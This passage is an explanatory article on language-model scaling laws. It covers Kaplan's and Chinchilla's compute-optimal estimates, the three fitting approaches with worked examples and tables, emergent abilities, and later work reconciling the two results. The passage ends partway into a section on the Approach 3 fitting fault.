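# Chinchilla scaling laws and emergent abilities in language models

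## What is scaled, and what is measured?

Scaling laws for language models are fitted formulas that relate how well a model predicts text to its size, the amount of text it was trained on, or the computation used to train it. The best-known are the Chinchilla scaling laws. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimated how best to divide a fixed computation budget between model size and training text, and tested the estimate with a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. In the same year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small language models do no better than guessing and larger ones do far better. It defined an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones.

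Text prediction improves smoothly with scale, along a curve that researchers can extrapolate, yet some abilities seem to appear unpredictably. Whether they really do depends a good deal on which variables each research group plotted.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its web text averaged 1.4 tokens per word. The model computes these probabilities with its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. During training, the model processes D tokens of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next.

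The usual measure of success is the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. At a probability of 0.9 the loss would be 0.11, and at 0.1 it would be 2.30. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens, and the average of these three values is 1.03. The loss is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

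### Training compute

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). The standard estimate for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is C ≈ 6ND, which Kaplan and colleagues derived by counting operations. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, which makes 2N operations. Computing how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, another 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the run.

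GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs, and Wei and colleagues list 3.14 × 10²³. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, including some that grow with the length of the input. Hoffmann and colleagues did a fuller count for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times the formula's estimates.

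The formula implies that, for a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. A budget of 6 × 10²³ FLOPs can train a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or one with a trillion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Both runs use the same amount of compute, but they may end at different losses.

### Power laws and irreducible loss

A power law has the form y = ax^b. Multiplying x by a factor k multiplies y by k^b, whatever the starting value of x. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b log x, so plotting log y against log x gives a straight line with slope b. Researchers plot scaling laws with both axes logarithmic so that they can extend this line to make a forecast.

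Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. When only the number of parameters limits the model, their fit is L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, excluding embedding parameters (the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers). It gives a loss of 3.37 for 10 million parameters, 2.83 for 100 million and 2.38 for a billion, so each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.84. The exponent for optimally allocated compute is smaller, at 0.050, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Returns diminish at a regular rate, and the compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their laws had not been derived from theory, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*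 (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear.

The line cannot continue forever, because text is partly unpredictable. Many different words can follow "She opened the door and saw", and even a perfect predictor could only give each its true probability. Its remaining loss, called the irreducible loss E, corresponds to the entropy of the text. Including E changes the law to L = E + ax^(−b), where only the part above E follows a power law.

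For example, if E is 2 and the reducible part starts at 2 and halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, the total loss runs 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25. On log-log axes, these points curve and flatten out towards 2. Subtracting 2 from each loss gives a straight line. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) subtract 1.9 from every loss before they fit a power law.

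Leaving E out also changes the slope. Kaplan and colleagues' laws have no such term. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) give this omission as one reason why Kaplan's loss falls with compute at an exponent of only 0.057 (from an earlier fit at a fixed batch size), while the reducible loss in the Chinchilla study falls at 0.178. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their own data but knew one had to come. They extrapolated their formulas and found a point where the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. It lies at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats per token, though they warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

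### How a gradual rise can look like a jump

Graphs of test scores usually plot scale on a logarithmic axis but the score on a linear one. Each equal step along the horizontal axis then multiplies scale by the same factor, and this alone can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model gains one point on a test for every 2 billion parameters. Models with 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters then score 0.05, 0.5, 5 and 50. These four points lie on a straight line if the parameter axis is linear, but if it is logarithmic, the curve stays near zero for most of its length and then rises steeply.

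Testing only a few model sizes can also make smooth improvement look like a jump. Wei and colleagues' survey includes four sizes of DeepMind's Gopher family: 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. The largest is 39 times the size of the next largest. If the share of correct answers followed the smooth S-shaped curve N²/(N² + 45²), where N is the number of parameters in billions, these four models would score 0.01, 0.1, 2.4 and 97.5 percent, which would look like a jump. Models with 20, 45 and 100 billion parameters would score 16, 50 and 83 percent, but the survey includes no Gopher models of those sizes.

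A reported jump may still be real. But four points of this kind fit a gradual rise and an abrupt one equally well, and only testing more models in the gap can show which is right. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) also notes that studies of emergent abilities often test very few sizes of any one model.

### Test scores

A downstream task tests the finished model on something other than its training objective, such as arithmetic, translation or exam questions. The usual method in this literature is few-shot prompting, which GPT-3 made popular. The tester puts a few solved examples into the model's input, adds a new problem, and lets the model continue the text, without changing its parameters. "Five-shot" means five solved examples.

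A metric then turns the output into a score. Under exact match, an answer earns 1 if it matches the reference completely and 0 otherwise, so a sum with one wrong digit scores the same as a blank. Guessing earns almost nothing on such a test. On a multiple-choice test, the tester commonly takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, and reports the share of questions answered correctly. Guessing does earn points on these tests. The Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark (MMLU), which covers 57 subjects from law to mathematics, has four options per question, so its chance level is 25 percent. GPT-3's 43.9 percent is therefore modest, though Hoffmann and colleagues quote only 34.5 percent for the average human rater (experts reach about 90). Scores on small tests are also noisy. One of the tasks that Wei and colleagues examined has 32 questions,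 so a single lucky answer raises the score by about three percentage points.

On a single multiple-choice question, a large drop in loss can leave the score unchanged, while a smaller drop can change it. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.10 and each of the three wrong options 0.30. A larger model raises the right option to 0.24, but one wrong option stays at 0.30. The loss on the right answer falls from 2.30 to 1.43, but the score is still 0 because a wrong option is still the most probable. A third model raises the right option to 0.31, making it the most probable. The loss falls by only about 0.26 more, but the score rises from 0 to 1.

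Something like this happens in real models. Wei and colleagues took six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, and measured the loss of Google's LaMDA models on the correct answers. Up to about 27 billion parameters, the scores stayed close to chance while the loss was falling.

That was the loss on the tasks themselves. The loss in a scaling law is a less direct measure of performance on a task, because it averages over all kinds of text, and three-digit sums make up very little of what people write. A model could get much better at them while the average hardly moved. Kaplan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020, noting that the smooth growth of an economy gives no clue to the particular inventions behind it. They wrote that whether lower loss improves performance on useful tasks still needed to be investigated.

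### Large models before Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues recommended how to divide compute between model size and training tokens. Their models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, and the larger ones needed fewer tokens to reach any given loss. The most efficient approach was therefore to train a very large model and stop early, at about 10 percent above the loss it would eventually have reached. In their fit, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues calculate that ten times the compute would then call for a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as many tokens (Kaplan and colleagues rounded to five and two). A thousand times the compute would call for a model about 155 times as large and six or seven times as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data", Kaplan and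 colleagues concluded. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues arrived at a different division. Pearce and Song attribute the difference mainly to Kaplan's group having studied small models and left out their embedding parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size would need at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. That estimate holds only if their formula predicts the best size correctly.

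For the next two years, developers of large models heavily prioritized size over training data. The figures below come from Hoffmann and colleagues' list, and the last column shows tokens per parameter.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
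| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

Wei and colleagues give 325 billion tokens for Gopher, which barely changes the comparison. Model size tripled while the amount of training text stayed about the same. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this to Kaplan's advice and the example of GPT-3's training setup. This is plausible, though Gundlach and colleagues caution that for many models of the period it is unclear which recipe the developers followed. Kaplan's exponents, however, imply that the amount of text should grow with compute. MT-NLG used about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3 (by the 6ND estimate), so by those exponents it should have been trained on about 30 percent more tokens, or some 390 billion, rather than the 270 billion it was trained on.

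## How did Hoffmann et al. find the best model size for a compute budget?

Developers of a large language model usually know their compute budget in advance because they know how many processors they have and for how long. They can train a model at that scale only once, so they can't try several sizes and keep the best. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained more than 400 smaller models, measured how the best size grew with compute, and extrapolated to 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, the amount DeepMind had used to train Gopher.

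Hoffmann et al. wanted the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D that minimise the final loss L(N, D) for a fixed compute C. Because C ≈ 6ND, choosing N also fixes D at about C/(6N). The loss is high if the model has too few parameters to fit the text well, however much it trains on, or so many that the compute runs out after too little text. The lowest loss lies between these extremes, at values written N_opt and D_opt.

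Hoffmann et al. assumed that the optimal number of parameters and the optimal number of training tokens follow power laws, N_opt ∝ C^a and D_opt ∝ C^b. Because C is proportional to N × D, a and b add up to 1, so a alone determines how to divide additional compute. If a is 0.5, the best model for four times the compute has twice the parameters and is trained on twice the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had found a to be 0.73.

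Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways, using models of 50 sizes, from 44 million to 16 billion parameters. Most had more than 500 million parameters, while many of the models in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million. The training text came from MassiveText, a collection of English web pages, books, news articles and code that Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues put together for Gopher (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021).

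### Approach 1: the lowest training curve at each budget

Hoffmann et al. plotted the training loss of models with 70 million to 10 billion parameters against the compute used so far. A small model needs little compute per token, so it processes a lot of text early on and its loss drops quickly before flattening out. A large model's loss falls more slowly but ends lower. The best model for a given compute budget is the one with the lowest loss at that point, and these lowest points together form the lower envelope of the curves.

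One complication is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during training, and Hoffmann and colleagues lowered it to a tenth of its peak along a cosine curve. If training stops before the learning rate has come down, the loss is higher than it needs to be. Stopping a run planned for 100 billion tokens at 20 billion therefore doesn't reliably show how well a run planned for 20 billion would do. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with schedules one to five times as long as the actual run, and the results were clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25 percent too long.

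For this reason they trained each model size four times, with schedule lengths that spanned a factor of 16. They smoothed the curves, interpolated between the measured points, and picked the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. All these points lay in the last 15 percent of a run, which also suggests that the schedule should end when training does. Power laws fitted to the points gave a = 0.50 and b = 0.50. At Gopher's budget, these power laws predict an optimum of 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens.

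Hoffmann et al. also give the learning rate schedule as one explanation for their disagreement with Kaplan et al., who trained most of their models for the same 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens. Losses taken from the middle of such runs are too high, so short training looks less effective than it is. Because short training matters most at small budgets, the error makes the best model at those budgets look smaller than it is, and the best size then appears to grow faster with compute than it does.

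Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two recommendations directly. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, the 2020 study implies a model of 4.68 billion parameters, while Approach 1 gives 2.86 billion. They trained models with 4.74 billion and 2.80 billion parameters, using the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. By the 6ND estimate, the larger model could process about 35 billion tokens and the smaller one about 60 billion. The smaller model reached a lower loss. The experiment was small, at less than a five-hundredth of Gopher's compute, but little differed between the two runs except how they divided compute between model size and training tokens.

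### Approach 2: IsoFLOP profiles

For their second estimate, Hoffmann et al. fixed the compute and varied the model size. At each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, they trained models of different sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, on as many tokens as the budget allowed. At 10²¹ FLOPs, for example, a model with 1 billion parameters can be trained on 167 billion tokens, but a model with 10 billion parameters on only 17 billion. The group matched each learning-rate schedule to the length of its run and used only the final loss. This gives fewer data points than Approach 1, which uses entire training curves, but each point comes from a completed run.

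An IsoFLOP profile plots final loss against model size for one compute budget. Hoffmann et al. trained enough model sizes at each of nine budgets to show where the loss reached its minimum. They fitted a parabola to each valley-shaped profile and took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget, even if it fell between two sizes they had trained. Power laws fitted to the nine optima gave exponents of a = 0.49 for model size and b = 0.51 for training tokens. For Gopher's compute budget, the predicted optimum was 63 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

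A parabola is symmetrical, but a real profile may be steeper on one side than the other. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines the systematic biases this kind of fit can introduce.

The forecast also depends on a long extrapolation, since Gopher's budget is 192 times the largest of the nine. With an exponent of 0.49, the best model size grows about 13-fold, from 4.8 billion parameters to 63 billion. To see how uncertain the exponent was, Hoffmann and colleagues refitted it to 100 random samples, each containing 80 percent of the data. The 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.462 and 0.534, which would lead to 54 billion and 79 billion parameters from the same starting point. An exponent of 0.73 would lead to about 220 billion, not far below Gopher's 280 billion. The best size is therefore uncertain by tens of billions of parameters, but the data are hard to reconcile with a model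 as large as Gopher.

Hoffmann et al. repeated the analysis on two other datasets, with four compute budgets for each. The exponent a was 0.50 for C4, a public collection of web text, and 0.53 for computer code from GitHub. So the result does not seem specific to MassiveText, at least when no text is repeated during training.

### Approach 3: a formula for the loss

The third estimate uses an explicit formula for the final loss of any combination of model size and training data:

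L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, because even with unlimited training, a model of limited size can only approximate the perfect predictor. The term B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens, and so for a limited number of updates.

The formula assumes that these two shortfalls add up, so doubling the training text lowers the predicted loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Hoffmann and colleagues justified this with a standard decomposition of prediction error and with results from optimisation theory, in which the speed of training does not depend on the number of parameters. They fitted the exponents rather than deriving them. Theory suggests an α of about 0.5 for simple networks with two layers, and a β of at most 0.5. The fitted values are lower, so large language models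 improve more slowly with size and data than these theoretical values suggest.

The group fitted the five constants to the final losses of the runs from Approaches 1 and 2. They minimised the Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. The Huber loss squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, which limits the influence of outliers. They set the threshold for a large error at 0.001, a difference of about 0.1 percent between the predicted and observed loss. With higher thresholds, the formula followed the small runs too closely and predicted the larger ones badly. Because the search can get stuck in a local minimum, they started it from a grid of 4,500 combinations of initial values and kept the best result. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

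With these values, doubling the number of parameters lowers the parameter term by 21 percent, and doubling the number of tokens lowers the data term by 18 percent. Halving the parameter term takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens.

### The optimum of the formula

To find the best model size, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula, so that N is the only variable left:

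L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

For a fixed budget, one percent more parameters means about one percent fewer tokens. The parameter term then falls by α percent of its value, and the data term rises by β percent of its value. A larger model is better as long as the fall is greater than the rise, and the two are equal at the optimum. E does not appear in this condition because the irreducible loss is the same for every model size.

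Solving for N and D gives

N_opt = G(C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G)(C/6)^b,

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

The exponents α and β alone determine how the optimum shifts with compute, while A and B affect only G, the starting point. If α and β were equal, model size and data would grow at the same rate. In the published fit β is smaller, so the data term falls more slowly and tokens must grow faster than model size to keep the two terms in balance. Hoffmann and colleagues give a = 0.46 and b = 0.54, with a range for a of only 0.454 to 0.455. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) consider that range implausibly narrow.

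### A worked example at Gopher's budget

For Gopher, N is 280 billion and D is 300 billion. The parameter term is 406.4/(2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34 = 0.052, and the data term is 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 = 0.251. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.993. The data term is nearly five times as large as the parameter term, so a small increase in training text would have lowered the predicted loss far more than the same percentage increase in parameters.

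The table compares Gopher with Chinchilla and with the formula's optimum for 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs. The last column is calculated from the unrounded terms.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Optimum | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 0.109 | 0.132 | 1.931 |

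Moving from Gopher to Chinchilla increases the parameter term by 0.031 but reduces the data term by 0.088. The total loss therefore falls by 0.057, or about 3 percent. The part of the loss that training can still reduce falls by almost a fifth, from 0.303 to 0.247.

Chinchilla has more than twice as many parameters as the optimum in the last row and less than half the tokens, yet its predicted loss is only 0.006 higher. The loss curve is very flat near its lowest point. For the same compute, half the optimal size (16 billion parameters) and twice the optimal size (64 billion) both give a predicted loss of about 1.936. With 10 billion parameters the predicted loss is 1.947, and with 140 billion it is 1.955. An error by a factor of two in the model size therefore raises the loss very little, and larger errors raise it increasingly. The flatness also makes the exact optimum hard to locate, because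 small errors in the measured losses can greatly change the estimated optimal size.

The optimum of 32 billion parameters differs from the 40 billion that the paper reports for the same budget because the published constants are rounded. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise constants in comments in the paper's source files, where E is 1.6934, α is 0.3392 and β is 0.2849. These give an optimum of 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. Because D is so large, rounding β down to 0.28 makes the data term about 13 percent too big at 100 billion tokens. This overstates the value of additional text and shifts the optimum towards a smaller model. With the more precise constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.002 above the minimum.

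### How well do the three estimates agree?

Hoffmann and colleagues describe their three sets of exponents as comparable, and all three are far from 0.73. But small differences between exponents lead to larger differences in predictions the further they are extrapolated. The next table gives each approach's estimate of the compute-optimal number of training tokens for a given model size.

| Parameters | Approach 1 | Approach 2 | Approach 3 |
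|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 20.0 billion | 27.1 billion |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 280 billion | 5.9 trillion | 7.1 trillion | 20.1 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from Approaches 1 and 2. The optimal ratio D/N changes as C^(b−a), so it stays almost constant when a and b are both close to 0.5. With the exponents from Approach 3, it rises by about 20 percent for every tenfold increase in compute. With those of Kaplan and colleagues, it falls to about a third of its value for the same increase. The 2020 and 2022 studies therefore disagree about both the right ratio for a particular model and how the ratio changes as budgets grow.

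According to Approach 1, a model of Gopher's size would be compute-optimal only with about 17 times Gopher's compute budget. A trillion-parameter model would require 221 times Gopher's budget.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the smaller model sizes in Approach 3 to how the fit handles small runs. The formula is less accurate for runs below about 10²¹ FLOPs, and the Huber loss treats many of them as outliers, so larger runs influence the result more. In those larger runs, the best model size grew slightly more slowly with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues later found a fault in the fitting procedure that accounts for much of the disagreement, and their corrected constants bring Approach 3 close to the other two.

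### Training Chinchilla

The estimates for Gopher's budget ranged from 40 billion to 67 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 70 billion, near the upper end, citing efficient use of data and hardware. They trained this model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It has 80 layers, like Gopher, but each layer is half as wide, which makes the model a quarter of the size. A smaller model also takes less compute to run after training.

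Gopher and Chinchilla used only roughly equal compute. The 6ND estimate is 5.04 × 10²³ FLOPs for Gopher and 5.88 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, which is 17 percent more. Wei and colleagues, who list slightly different token counts, give 5.46 × 10²³ and 5.63 × 10²³, a difference of only 3 percent. Even the larger difference would explain little of Chinchilla's lower loss. If Gopher had been trained on 17 percent more text, the formula predicts its loss would have been 1.983, still well above Chinchilla's 1.937.

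Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. The table gives some of the scores. They are percentages except in the last row, where lower is better.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 subjects, five-shot | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-Bench, average of 62 tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Natural Questions, factual questions, 64-shot | 28.2 | 35.5 |
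| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA, common sense | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 7.75 | 7.16 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the last row corresponds to a fall in loss from 2.05 to 1.97. The formula describes the loss on MassiveText, so its predictions are not directly comparable with these values, which were measured on the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103.

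On MMLU, Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects, the same in two and lower in four. Its average was also above the 63.4 percent that 73 forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023, more than a year later. On BIG-Bench, it scored lower than Gopher on four of the 62 tasks. Five of the eight subjects and tasks on which it did worse involve mathematics or formal reasoning: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic, mathematical induction and logical arguments. Some of these differences are only a few points and may be noise, but the gains were clearly not uniform. The formula had predicted a fall of about 3 percent in the loss, but nobody could have used it to predict that the MMLU average would rise by 7.6 points, or that the anatomy score would rise by 14 points while the machine learning score stayed the same.

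Google's PaLM, released shortly afterwards, offers a partial check from outside DeepMind. Google trained the 540-billion-parameter model on 768 billion tokens, using about five times Chinchilla's compute. In *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that PaLM outperformed Chinchilla on a range of tasks and argued that their methods predicted this. Their published formula does give PaLM a slightly lower loss, 1.925 against 1.937. They recommended 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens for PaLM's budget, which would lower the predicted loss to 1.888. The comparison is loose because PaLM's training text was different, but it illustrates that a badly proportioned model can outperform a better-proportioned one if it has enough extra compute.

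### Other differences between Chinchilla and Gopher

Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in how it was trained. Rae and colleagues had trained Gopher with Adam, a standard algorithm for updating the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used a variant called AdamW and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a test with a 680-million-parameter model, the new setup clearly outperformed the old one. Part of Chinchilla's advantage must therefore come from better training methods, but Hoffmann and colleagues do not report how much. Their much smaller experiment at 10²¹ FLOPs suggests that the division of compute between model size and training text matters by itself.

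The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also changed slightly. About 94 percent of Chinchilla's tokens are the same as Gopher's, and Hoffmann and colleagues say the new version helps particularly with mathematics and chemistry. The mix of training text shifted slightly toward books and away from web pages.

Test leakage is a more serious concern for some of the results. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include passages from the tests. Rae and colleagues had removed training documents that closely resembled the test material, but only for tests that existed when they compiled MassiveText in November 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues advise caution about the results on predicting text, including WikiText-103 and the Pile, a collection of texts from many sources. On the Pile, Chinchilla's loss per byte was 3 percent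 lower than Gopher's for general web pages but 16 percent lower for Project Gutenberg books. The larger share of books in the training mixture could explain this, as could leakage. Hoffmann's group therefore relied more on MMLU, BIG-Bench and tests of factual knowledge and common sense, where it considered leakage less of a problem.

### The limits of the evidence

Chinchilla and Gopher were the only two comparable runs at this scale, and the group trained Chinchilla only once. The comparison is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but much weaker evidence for the best size, because there were no runs with, for example, 35 billion or 140 billion parameters at the same compute. According to the formula, a 35-billion-parameter model would have done about as well as Chinchilla or slightly better. The evidence for 20 tokens per parameter therefore comes mainly from the smaller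 runs and the extrapolation from them.

That extrapolation relies on a single power law holding from the smallest runs to the largest. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that it does not quite hold when they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the points on the lower envelope and got different slopes. The best model size grew more slowly at high compute than a constant exponent would predict. They did not correct for this curvature and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large budgets.

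The estimates also apply only to training on fresh text. All the runs in the scaling analysis used less than one epoch, or full pass through the dataset, and Hoffmann and colleagues left repeated text to later work. Chinchilla itself was trained on some repeated text. Its 1.4 trillion tokens amount to about 60 percent of MassiveText, but the group drew more heavily on some parts of the collection than on others, going through the main set of web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times.

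## How well have the Chinchilla estimates held up?

Hoffmann and colleagues made three independent claims: that the best model size and the best number of training tokens grow at the same rate as compute increases, that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, and that a formula fitted to small runs accurately predicts the loss at much larger compute budgets. Later work supports equal growth fairly well for text models and the figure of 20 only roughly. It also gives good reason to distrust long-range forecasts of the loss.

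### Why Kaplan and colleagues found a different exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule for the gap between Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and their own of about 0.50, but they did not show that a badly matched schedule changes which model size is best. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one suspected error after another. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two web text datasets, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb.

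They started from an exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had measured directly. The better-known 0.73 is adjusted for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between updates. Each row of the table keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row removes the learning-rate decay.

| Method | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
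|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Final layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The final layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when measuring model size and compute, so they understated compute by about 10 percent for the larger models and 90 percent for the smallest. The omission shrinks a small model's recorded size and compute by the same factor. On a log-log plot, this moves the points for small models down a line of slope 1, so a line fitted through all the points becomes too steep.

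Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which is more than the smallest models should have processed in their entire training. These models couldn't learn efficiently until the warmup ended, so the best model for a small compute budget seemed to be smaller, and to need more text, than it really was. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

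Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, only lowered the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57. Tuning the optimiser accounted for the rest of the difference from Chinchilla's exponent. Kaplan's fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens gave small models only a few hundred updates, so Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, learning rate and one AdamW setting separately for each model size. They kept the learning rate constant after warmup and still got an exponent close to 0.50. Their fit also predicted a model within 15 percent of Chinchilla's size for Chinchilla's budget. Learning-rate decay is therefore not needed to find the right split of compute between model size and data, although it lowers the loss, and by more at larger budgets.

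The group tuned these settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could bias the results towards that ratio. They think this is unlikely to matter much, because at small sizes the original settings had already favoured longer runs, and because the tuned settings gave similar results on OpenWebText2, which they had not used for tuning.

Pearce and Song approached the problem mainly by calculation. From the model designs in the Chinchilla study, they estimated that a model with N non-embedding parameters has about N + 47,491 × N^(1/3) parameters in total. Embeddings therefore make up 83 percent of the total at 1 million non-embedding parameters, half at 10 million and less than 5 percent at a billion. They combined this formula with Hoffmann's loss formula to simulate the training curves of 20 models in Kaplan's size range. Counting only non-embedding parameters and compute, they got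 a fitted exponent of 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with the refitted constants described below. In these units the true relationship is a curve on a log-log plot, but over Kaplan's range it is close enough to a straight line to be mistaken for a power law.

"Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws" reports a test of whether the two estimates differ because of how parameters were counted, using five tiny models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The optimal model size grew as compute to the power 0.49 when all parameters were counted, and 0.74 when embedding parameters were left out. Giving each training length its own learning-rate decay schedule raised the exponent for total parameters slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall.

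Both groups conclude that an exponent near 0.50 is right, that Kaplan's way of counting distorted the slope at small scale, and that learning-rate decay explains little. They disagree about how much the counting matters: it accounts for the whole difference between 0.73 and 0.50 in Pearce and Song's simulation, but less than half of the fall from about 0.85 to 0.50 in Porian and colleagues' experiments, where most of the rest comes from warmup and tuning. Part of the disagreement arises because Pearce and Song started from the adjusted exponent and Porian's group from the raw one. With a tuned optimiser but Kaplan's original counting and warmup, Porian and colleagues got 0.72, close to the adjusted value of 0.73.

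Porian's experiments give better estimates of the size of each effect because they used about as much compute as Kaplan's, roughly a thousand times more than Pearce and Song's. But the simulation shows that the counting error would have misled Kaplan and colleagues even if every model had been perfectly trained. All of these errors shrink as models grow, so there was no good reason to extend the exponent of 0.73 to models as large as GPT-3. At that size, the final layer is a negligible part of the model and 1.6 billion tokens is a short warmup.

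### The fault in Approach 3

Approach 3, which fitted a formula to the final losses, also disagreed with Hoffmann's other two estimates. Besiroglu and colleagues tried to replicate it using data they recovered from a figure in Hoffmann's paper.

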